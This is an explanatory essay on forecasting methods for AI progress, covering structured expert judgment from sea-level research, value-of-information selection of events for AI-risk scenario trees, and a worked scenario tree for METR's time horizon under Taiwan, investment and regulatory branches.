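A scenario tree also needs conditional forecasts, and AI systems have a weaker record on these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few people could afford to ask them about every branch of a large tree. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, far too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems had improved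 since then but were still worse than top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an event would cause. Because fast AI progress can prompt export controls, the expected time horizon could be longer in futures with new controls than in futures without them, even if the controls slow progress. To estimate the effect of the controls, a forecaster has to compare futures that were alike until the controls were imposed. The institute is testing whether AI can do this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

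AI systems also share people's tendency to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. An AI system's overall accuracy is therefore a better reason to trust its forecast of an election or a new export rule than its forecast of METR's time horizon.

Tournament results are also weak evidence of how well a forecaster estimates the probability of rare events. If no blockade happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance has a Brier score of 0.0004 and one who gave it 8% has a score of 0.0064. That difference is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between questions, but the second forecast makes the blockade branch of a scenario tree four times as likely. A few months of results on common events can show whether an AI system is generally skilled,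 but they can't show whether it should have given a rare event an 8% chance instead of 2%.

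## Expert panels and ice-sheet models in sea-level projections

Nobody has ever measured a large ice sheet collapsing, so sea-level scientists, like someone forecasting a blockade of Taiwan, have no record on which to test a forecast. They have useful models of the other causes of rising seas, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers. But their models of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets omit or poorly represent some of the processes that could break up the ice.

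Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used experts for the ice sheets and kept an existing projection framework for everything else:

sea-level rise = thermal expansion + glaciers + changes in water stored on land + ice sheets.

A computer draws a random value from the distribution for each term, adds the values up, and repeats this many times. Expert judgment is used only for the ice sheets, where the models are weakest. Their distribution comes from structured expert judgment, a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates, often with test questions to score the experts.

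### The 2018 panel

Bamber and colleagues recruited 22 ice-sheet researchers for two workshops, one in Washington and one near London. For each ice sheet, the experts estimated how much snow would accumulate, how much meltwater would run off and how much ice would flow into the sea. They did this for four dates from 2050 to 2300 and for two temperature paths, which reach 2°C and 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. Because the temperatures were specified, the experts could estimate ice loss without also having to predict emissions and how the climate would respond to them.

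Each expert gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered privately, which took about six to eight hours. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, though few did.

They also answered 16 test questions whose answers the analysts knew or could find out. An earlier ice-sheet panel, for example, had to estimate the average gain or loss of ice per square metre on Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010. An expert is unlikely to remember that figure but should be able to give a sensible range.

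The results for 2100, in centimetres above the level in 2000, were:

| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 5th–95th percentile | Total rise, median | Total rise, 5th–95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 | 3–81 | 69 | 36–126 |
| 5°C | 51 | 7–178 | 111 | 62–238 |

The ranges stretch much further upward than downward because the experts thought strong warming could set off instabilities in the ice. Their uncertainty had grown since a similar panel in 2012 because new research had identified more ways for the ice to break up.

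The experts also judged how likely extreme outcomes were to occur together. For instance, they estimated the probability that Greenland's runoff would exceed its 95th percentile if its ice discharge did. This probability would be 5% if the two were independent. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile of the combined contribution is 8.2 metres if the three ice sheets are independent and 9.7 metres with the dependence the experts described. Adding the three 95th percentiles gives 12.1 metres, which would be correct only if all three ice sheets always reached their extremes together. AI forecasters could similarly ask how likely investment is to fall below its 5th percentile if chip deliveries do.

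### Cooke's classical model

Bamber and colleagues weighted the experts using the classical model, which co-author Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. The model calculates each expert's performance weight from two scores, calibration and informativeness.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th another 45%, and above the 95th the remaining 5%. Call these expected shares p_i, and let s_i be the shares in which the N true values actually fell. The distance between them is

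D = Σ s_i × ln(s_i / p_i),

and the calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × D),

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a score near 0 means that bad luck is an implausible excuse.

Informativeness rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval containing every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r_i is the share of that interval in an expert's bin i, the score for the question is

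I = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / r_i),

which the analyst averages over the questions. (This version treats all values in the interval as equally likely beforehand. A logarithmic version suits quantities that experts think about in orders of magnitude.) The expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C reaches a chosen cutoff, and zero otherwise.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, each with an interval from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same percentiles for every question.

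| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

B is twice as informative as A, but four of the ten true values fell outside B's 90% ranges, so A gets most of the weight. If six had fallen outside (three at each end), B's calibration score would have dropped to 0.002. Bamber and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.01, which would have given B no weight.

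Calibration usually dominates the product. In the ice-sheet panel, calibration varied by seven orders of magnitude, while informativeness varied by less than a factor of three. The cutoff also discourages gaming, because with it experts can maximise their long-run expected weight only by stating the percentiles they really believe.

Eight of the ice-sheet experts passed the cutoff, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. The cutoff that maximised the pooled forecast's score would have kept only two people. Bamber and colleagues chose a looser one so that both workshops were represented, which barely lowered the score.

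When a few experts get most of the weight, their mistakes affect the result more. Four experts mistakenly counted all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice that already displaced water and so wouldn't raise the sea level. One of the four had a large weight, and the team had to correct that person's figures with an ice-sheet model.

### Averaging probabilities or percentiles

Once the experts have weights, there are two obvious ways to combine their distributions. One is to average the probabilities they give to each outcome, which produces a mixture. The other is to average their 5th percentiles, then their medians, then their 95th percentiles.

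In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) show the difference between averaging percentiles and averaging probabilities, using two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles equally gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range and lies where neither expects the answer to be. The 80% and 20% weights from the example above give 2 to 3, which has the same problems. Averaging the probabilities with those weights puts at least 72% on 0 to 1 and at least 18% on 10 to 11, so the disagreement remains visible.

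The extra width of a mixture is usually worth having, because most experts are poorly calibrated. In the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues examined, a standard statistical test based on experts' answers to test questions rejected the calibration of about three quarters of the 530 experts at the 5% level.

Averaging experts' probability distributions helps even when the user wants a single number. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to the correct answer of 200, because a few very high guesses can raise an average without moving the pooled median much.

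Across 570 such predictions, averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times that of an equal-weight pool's median and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted pool's. The equal-weight pool's error was therefore only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's (1.65/1.46). Most of the improvement came from asking experts for full ranges and averaging their probabilities, which requires no test questions.

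### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

An early comparison unfairly favored the classical model, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). The model's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but the comparison scored the pooled forecasts with the model's own measure, on the same questions that had set the weights.

Cross-validation removes the second problem. The analyst sets the weights using some of the test questions and scores the pooled forecasts on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in 2017. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, using 80% of the questions in each to set the weights. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49, and their score was typically 1.63 times as high.

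The gain came from narrower ranges. Equal weights did slightly better on calibration alone, averaging 0.54 against 0.43, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Someone who mainly fears being surprised by an extreme outcome may reasonably prefer the wider, equal-weight forecast.

The gain was also larger in studies with at least one very good expert. The ratio of scores was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration was above 0.5, and 1.2 in the other studies.

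Critics doubt that a handful of questions can identify good experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, whereas a typical panel has about ten test questions. Others have suggested that differences in scores reflect temporary influences such as tiredness or the choice of questions.

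To test whether the differences between experts were only noise, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. With noise alone, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that about one panel in five has no real differences between its experts.

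It is easier to know that good experts exist than to identify them in a particular panel. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the ice-sheet panel's weights from every possible set of 13 of its 16 questions, seven experts each received no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Bamber and colleagues used a looser cutoff, which spread the weight over several experts, and found that dropping any single question hardly changed the pooled result. An AI panel that uses performance weights should also spread them over several people.

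The choice of weights can change the result a lot. In a small follow-up to the 2012 panel, which Bamber and colleagues describe in their supplement, nine experts estimated how much ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 under 3°C of warming. The median was 58 centimetres with equal weights and 31 centimetres with performance weights, which kept only two of the nine experts.

### A separate low-confidence range

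In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, considered four sea-level projections that differed mainly in their treatment of the ice sheets. Two used groups of ice-sheet models, which broadly agreed, and the IPCC gave their results medium confidence. The third used a single Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, and the fourth used estimates from Bamber and colleagues' expert panel. The IPCC assigned low confidence to ranges that included these two, because there was little evidence about the extra processes and researchers disagreed about them.

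*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains how the IPCC used a probability box to combine the projections at each level of confidence. For each percentile, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value that any of the distributions gives. The "likely" range, for example, runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile of the medium-confidence projections. This method requires no weights, so the IPCC's authors didn't have to agree on how probable a collapse was.

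Earlier IPCC reports had handled the problem less well. The first three left rapid ice loss out of their tables, and the IPCC declined to give a likely range in the fourth, in 2007. The fifth, in 2013, gave one and added a caveat that an ice-sheet collapse in Antarctica could raise sea level by several tenths of a metre more. Kopp and colleagues checked five regional assessments that were written without an IPCC author's help and used the 2013 figures. Four of them treated the likely range as having a 90% probability, when the IPCC meant about 66%, and only one cited the caveat as a reason to consider higher values.

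In 2021 the IPCC therefore put the low-confidence figures in the same tables and charts as the main ones. A dashed line in its summary for policymakers shows a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline. The IPCC also warns that it can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, as RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, notes. It is still unclear whether local planners now use the figures correctly.

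A reader who copies the AI Futures Project's August dates into a plan can just as easily leave out the condition attached to them. A second row in the same table, giving a low-confidence range that allows for war, regulation and an economic slump, would be harder to overlook than that condition.

### Putting the ranges back together

Separate ranges are honest but awkward to use. Someone designing a flood barrier may need one distribution, and the IPCC didn't provide a 90% range. Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise*, propose one that follows the models in the middle and draws increasingly on the low-confidence projections towards the extremes. At percentile p, the fused value is

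F(p) = w(p) × M(p) + (1 − w(p)) × B(p),

where M is the average of the two medium-confidence projections and B is the outer edge of the box around all four. The weight w is 1 between the 17th and 83rd percentiles and falls in a straight line to 0 at either end. At the 95th percentile, the models' weight is down to 29%.

Here are the projections for 2100, in metres, with very high emissions (or 5°C of warming for the expert panel, which also used a slightly earlier baseline):

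| Projection | Median | 17th–83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, medium confidence | 0.8 | 0.6–1.0 | – |
| IPCC, low confidence | 0.9 | 0.6–1.6 | 2.3 |
| Bamber and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.8–1.7 | 2.4 |
| Grandey and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.6–0.9 | 1.9 |

The fusion averages percentiles, which Cooke and colleagues call a severe mistake when combining experts' judgments. Grandey and colleagues do it deliberately because they trust different sources for different parts of the distribution. But they chose the shape of the weighting function w by their own judgment, and that choice affects the result. The fusion gives a 16% chance of more than 1 metre of sea-level rise by 2100, while the four projections behind it range from 2% to 51%. For this reason, Grandey and colleagues recommend publishing the separate projections or the box alongside the fusion.

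Another way to combine expert judgment with an ice-sheet model is to adjust the model until its output matches the experts' distribution. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* did this and obtained a 90% range of 0.14 to 0.55 metres for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100. Adding observations hardly changed the range. The adjusted model offers a physical explanation of the experts' numbers, but because it was fitted to those numbers, its agreement with them can't show that the experts were right.

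More recent research suggests that the low-confidence range matters less in the near term. ICCI's *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans* (2026) summarises a finding that today's rate of Antarctic ice loss strongly predicts the continent's contribution to sea-level rise until about 2055, whatever happens to emissions. SAEF's *Antarctica offers 30 years of predictability in sea-level rise* reports that the results rule out the IPCC's high-impact storyline for that period. The ice responds slowly because it is so thick, but instabilities make projections much less certain later in the century. Installed chips would similarly delay the effects of a shock to AI, though for much less time, so a political range should widen with time instead of applying equally to next month and to 2029.

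### The IDEA protocol and AI panels

Experts can also improve their estimates by discussing them. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) builds this into the procedure, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes:

1. Each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons.
2. The group sees the collected estimates and discusses the largest disagreements.
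3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

The discussion in the IDEA protocol is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, without pushing the group towards consensus. Experts give their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Letting them choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence. IDEA can be cheaper than the classical model because it doesn't depend on test questions, but without them nobody can tell whose ranges to trust.

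AI researchers have used IDEA to turn benchmark results into estimates of harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task a hypothetical language model could solve on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. They repeated the estimate for harder tasks, which linked benchmark performance to risk. The same approach could estimate what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters guessed individually.

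The experts' workload grows quickly as a model gets more detailed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a convenience sample of nine experts. One ransomware scenario alone had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range and reasons for each.

In AI, Cooke's weights have mainly been used to combine language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) treated several models as the experts and scored them on test questions in each subject. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable, much as SAGE's weights helped deal with weak forecasters.

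Language models might also replace human panels, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores this for risk estimates. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were interested because few people understand both AI development and a particular area of risk, and their time is expensive. But some worried that the approach was new and unproven, and the workshop's report calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

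### What a panel on AI's political drivers would need

Test questions for such a panel are easier to find than for ice sheets, because statistics on trade, spending and regulation appear every month or quarter. Suitable ones might include:

| Driver | Possible test question |
|---|---|
| Chip supply | What will be the value of Taiwan's chip exports next quarter? |
| Investment | How much will Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together report in capital spending next quarter? |
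| Policy | How many Chinese organisations will the United States add to its export blacklist in the next three months? |

The questions should also be as unrelated as possible. The calibration score treats each answer as separate evidence, but one surprising export rule could push the answers to five questions about chips outside an expert's ranges. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for test questions that depend on one another.

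No single profession covers all three drivers. A semiconductor analyst may give excellent ranges for chip exports and poor ones for legislation, so a single weight for every question would be misleading. It would be better to score people separately on each driver, as the study of language models did by subject. Bamber and colleagues put the minimum panel size at about six and see diminishing returns above 20. Six specialists for each driver would make a panel of 18, each answering perhaps ten or more test questions. With fewer questions, equal weights are safer, for the reasons that apply to election forecasts.

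The panel could then make conditional forecasts, such as how far chip deliveries would fall under a given export rule. A precedent from economics is *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), which used the classical model to combine experts' estimates of how the price of each type of food would change under different scenarios.

High scores on these questions, like tournament results, wouldn't show that someone can judge a blockade. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* raises this objection to expert assessments of ice sheets, arguing that experts are hard to calibrate against known data when the phenomenon has never been observed and its causes are poorly understood. Cross-validation doesn't answer the objection, because it only uses one set of ordinary questions to predict scores on another. The test is also a weak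 measure of how well experts judge extremes. With 16 questions, even a perfectly calibrated expert should expect only 0.8 true values above the 95th percentile, so one chance result can decide how good that expert's upper limits look.

Performance weights are therefore most useful for ordinary changes in chip deliveries, spending and regulation, where next quarter's figures resemble last quarter's. A panel can still estimate the probability of a blockade and the damage it would cause, but a forecast that relies on those estimates should show them as a low-confidence range next to the trend.

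## Choosing which events to put in a tree: interviews on AI risk

Each yes-or-no event added to a scenario tree doubles the number of branches, so a forecaster has to choose which few events to include. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to choose them. From May 2022 to October 2023, they and other researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked people which nearer-term events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

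The researchers call extinction the ultimate question, and define it as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Someone who wants to know when AI will reach a certain time horizon could use the same procedure with that as the ultimate question.

### From interviews to questions

The team interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or governance, and three were superforecasters. Each person first estimated the risk of extinction, then thought of events that could happen by a given year, often 2030, and that would usually raise that estimate a lot. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely. They then chose the best event, estimated the risk of extinction again assuming it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the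 most valuable questions.

Most of the ideas were too vague to resolve. For example, one interviewee suggested that countries might build AI into their nuclear launch process. The researchers turned this into a question that resolves yes if, among other possibilities, an official of a nuclear power states by 2030 that the country has done this or plans to. They wrote 75 questions this way.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. These estimates helped the researchers choose a shortlist, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. They rated 13 of the new questions, along with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet on events with play money. Eleven experts also rated a few questions each. The experts put the risk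 of extinction at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

### Value of information

The value of information (VOI) measures how much a forecaster expects to revise the answer to the ultimate question, U, after learning whether an event, c, happened:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability a is from an old probability b:

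KL(a, b) = a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The most informative event possible would settle the ultimate question completely. Its value equals the entropy of the forecaster's current estimate, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −P(U) × log₂P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U)).

McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by H, which lets them compare people who start from very different estimates. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and considers two events:

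| Event | Probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts down a country's power grid for a month | 0.1% | 20% | 0.98% | 0.8% |
| AI revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 30% | 2% | 0.57% | 3.5% |

The grid failure would multiply the forecaster's estimate by 20, but it scores less than a quarter as much as the revenue question. This is because the failure almost certainly won't happen, and the estimate would barely change if it didn't.

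A rare event can still score well if much of the total risk comes from futures in which it happens. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or other parts of ordinary life. If that happened, the forecaster would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. Futures with such an event therefore accounted for half of the total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, out of 0.1%), and the question scored 25% of the maximum. In the grid example, futures with the event account for only 2% of the risk.

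### What the superforecasters found informative

Here are the two highest-scoring questions and several on politics, spending and capabilities. Scores are percentages of the maximum VOI, and the probabilities are the superforecasters' averages.

| Event and deadline | Probability | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds weakly (2050) | 6% | 6.34% | – |
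| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life (2030) | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| High AI spending, but safety is difficult and gets little political attention (2070) | 38% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test (2030, platform question) | 43% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI arms race with no dominant actor (2030) | 39% | 0.26% | 0.37% |
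| The US restricts computing capacity (2050, platform question) | – | 0.13% | – |

New questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions (p = .025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = .10).

The comparison somewhat favors the new questions because they were written to be informative about extinction, while the platform questions were simply popular. Most of the 13 had also passed a screening, so their average doesn't represent all 75. Without the superforecaster who produced the extreme 25% score, the average for the new 2030 questions would fall by about a third, but they would still be about six times as informative as the platform questions.

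The ranking within the new set is much less certain. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in average score between any two questions. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed. The experts' top question, whether the world would still lack a safe, human-level AI system in 2070, scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters.

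Social, political and economic topics made up 24% of the topic labels in the new set and 33% in the platform set (a question could have several labels). Alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and harms from AI took up more of the new set, as one would expect from asking AI safety experts about extinction. A forecaster looking for political or economic drivers of AI progress should also interview chip analysts, investors and trade lawyers.

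### A different ultimate question

Compute restrictions could have a large effect on AI progress despite their low score. A restriction that delayed a capability by five years would still leave most of the century for extinction to occur. Its effects on the estimate could also cancel out. Governments are more likely to restrict computing if AI already looks dangerous, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but the restrictions might make AI safer, which is a reason to lower it.

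The wording probably reduced the score further. A limit imposed by a single American city would count, even if it barely affected AI companies. The arms-race question is also hard to interpret, because a boom in private investment could make the answer yes even without a race between governments.

The Taiwan blockade from the election section shows how much the ultimate question matters. The forecaster there gave a blockade an 8% chance. Suppose the same person puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and would lower it to 0.8% after a blockade because AI would arrive later:

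| Ultimate question | Probability with a blockade | Probability without one | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon passes 200 hours by November 2027 | 30% | 90% | 17% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.8% | 1.02% | 0.03% |

The blockade ranks near the bottom of the events to include in this forecaster's extinction tree but near the top for a tree about the time horizon. The interviews' 10% minimum probability would have excluded it from both. The formula already accounts for an event's probability, so a forecaster can drop the minimum and choose events by score.

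When the ultimate question asks for a date, it has many possible answers instead of two. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) explains how to extend the measure to such questions, so a forecaster could score each event by how much it would change the probabilities of 2027, 2028 and so on.

Two high-scoring events may also carry much of the same information. If investors abandon AI companies, those companies will probably cut their data-centre spending, so learning about the cuts would add little. To allow for overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. On average, their estimate of extinction risk would rise 10.7-fold if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times its current level if none did. The researchers didn't ask the experts to do this because it took so much work.

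### Unstable scores

Comparing the superforecasters' quick and careful answers gives a rough check on reliability. For questions resolving by 2030, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.03. The revenue question scored zero with every superforecaster who rated it in the quick round, but came second among the 2030 questions in the careful round two months later. For later deadlines, the correlation was 0.99, although one person's extreme answers about mass deaths probably explain most of that correlation.

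Tiny probabilities make the problem worse, because the score depends on ratios that people can't judge precisely. Between the main survey and the survey on combinations, one superforecaster raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another from 1% to 4.2%. The group's average rose to 0.94%, nearly four times its earlier level, although the other five people kept their estimates the same. Several forecasters also gave inconsistent answers at first, implying that the event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all.

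It can be unclear whether an event should raise or lower a forecast of the risk. The experts' answers implied that extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI shut many people out of ordinary life than if it didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary commented that such an event could instead reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. In a related project, people with similar views expected the risk to fall after AI disasters that killed many people or caused great damage. The results may differ because of the type of disaster or the choice of experts.

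The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises a broader objection to comparing people by which conditional questions matter most to them. People often disagree because they see the world differently, and a shared list of events can miss these differences. A chip analyst and a diplomat might each add to a tree events that the other would never think of.

### Do people know what would change their minds?

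All of these scores are people's predictions of their own future opinions, and nobody has checked them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. The earliest deadline among the carefully rated questions is June 2027, for OpenAI to announce that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI.

The institute invited the public to forecast the top questions in August 2024, including through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series. Few people have taken part. By January 2025, 16 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, and put the chance at 7.9%. In December 2025, a handful of traders on Manifold's question of the same name put it at 34%.

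The answers to Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* in May 2026 are consistent only if AI revenue is certain to keep doubling and developers are certain not to shut down a power-seeking AI. Traders put the risk of extinction at 13% if revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't, which implies an overall risk of at most 13%. They also put the risk at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't, which implies an overall risk of at least 13%.

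A better test would use updates that people actually make. Dai and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, did this with 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, an AI model had to name a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day period and move the market. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the smaller question resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, achieved an average VOI of 0.016 bits. Picking a random moment in the period would have achieved 0.007 bits, and picking the best moment in hindsight would have achieved 0.129.

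Newer models may do better, since models with higher results on the Epoch Capabilities Index tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.90). Market prices also move for unrelated reasons, so the measure is noisy. But Claude's questions did contain useful information, because other AI forecasters' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176 when they learned the answers.

Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on its score. One market was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. A question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits, because the market moved when police arrested two people. A nearly identical question required formal charges, which came four days later, and scored only 0.002 bits. Similarly, a forecaster building an AI tree should ask when a government will announce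 an export rule rather than when it will take effect, because expectations may have adjusted long before then.

The interviews and question writing took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could reduce it. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers asked models to predict which facts their forecasts would disagree on, then had them make many separate forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. The facts on which the forecasts actually differed overlapped with the predicted ones less than they would have by chance. On the Metaculus questions, the models could use web searches when forecasting but not when predicting their disagreements, but in basketball they used the same reports on the teams for both.

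People may be better than these models at reporting their own beliefs, though the unstable scores in the extinction study give some reason to doubt this. Reber and colleagues recommend instead comparing finished forecasts to find the assumptions on which they differ. For an AI tree, several people could each write a forecast of the time horizon with their reasons. If they all expect the same chip deliveries but disagree about whether investors will keep paying for data centres, the tree should branch first on investment.

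## A worked scenario tree: Taiwan, investment and regulation

After choosing the events for a scenario tree, a forecaster has to give each branch a probability and its own forecast. Suppose the forecaster wants to predict when METR's time horizon will have doubled five more times, from 40 hours in November 2026 to 1,280 hours, or nearly eight working months. The probabilities and doubling times below are illustrative.

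If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches the milestone after 20 months. The forecaster thinks the pace could change at month 6, when the horizon will have doubled 1.5 times. The other 3.5 doublings then depend on the branch:

arrival in months = 6 + 3.5 × new doubling time.

| Branch | Probability | Doubling time after month 6 | Milestone reached | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed acceleration | 10% | 3 months | 16.5 months | April 2028 |
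| Baseline | 65% | 4 months | 20 months | July 2028 |
| Investment or regulatory slowdown | 15% | 8 months | 34 months | September 2029 |
| Taiwan conflict | 10% | 16 months | 62 months | January 2032 |

The mean is

0.10 × 16.5 + 0.65 × 20 + 0.15 × 34 + 0.10 × 62 ≈ 26 months.

The median is 20 months, because 10% of the probability falls before month 20 and 25% falls after it.

### Why the mean moves and the median doesn't

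Suppose the forecaster becomes more worried about Taiwan and moves 10 percentage points of probability from the baseline branch to the conflict branch. The mean rises to about 30 months, but the median stays at 20.

The mean depends on how far the probability moves, so moving ten percentage points from month 20 to month 62 raises it by 0.10 × 42, or 4.2 months. The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it. It doesn't change here, because the milestone still arrives by month 20 in more than half of futures (65%, down from 75%). The median would change only if the forecaster moved more than 25 points out of the baseline, and it would then jump to 34 months.

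The median also doesn't depend on how bad the conflict branch is. If a war stopped the horizon from ever reaching 1,280 hours, the tree would have no finite mean, but its median would still be 20 months. Someone who reads only the median would therefore miss the war risk. Using only the mean would lead them to plan for January 2029, a date that doesn't match any of the branches.

### Giving each branch its own spread

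A single date per branch is too precise, since the horizon could grow faster or slower than expected even if no political event occurs. Suppose the 80% range in each branch runs from its date divided by 1.4 to its date multiplied by 1.4. The baseline then covers roughly 14 to 28 months. With a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) in every branch, the results are:

| | 10% chance of conflict | 20% chance of conflict |
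|---|---|---|
| Mean, single dates | 26.0 months | 30.2 months |
| Mean, with spread | 26.9 months | 31.2 months |
| Median, single dates | 20 months | 20 months |
| Median, with spread | 21.8 months | 23.4 months |
| Chance within 24 months, single dates | 75% | 65% |
| Chance within 24 months, with spread | 60% | 52% |

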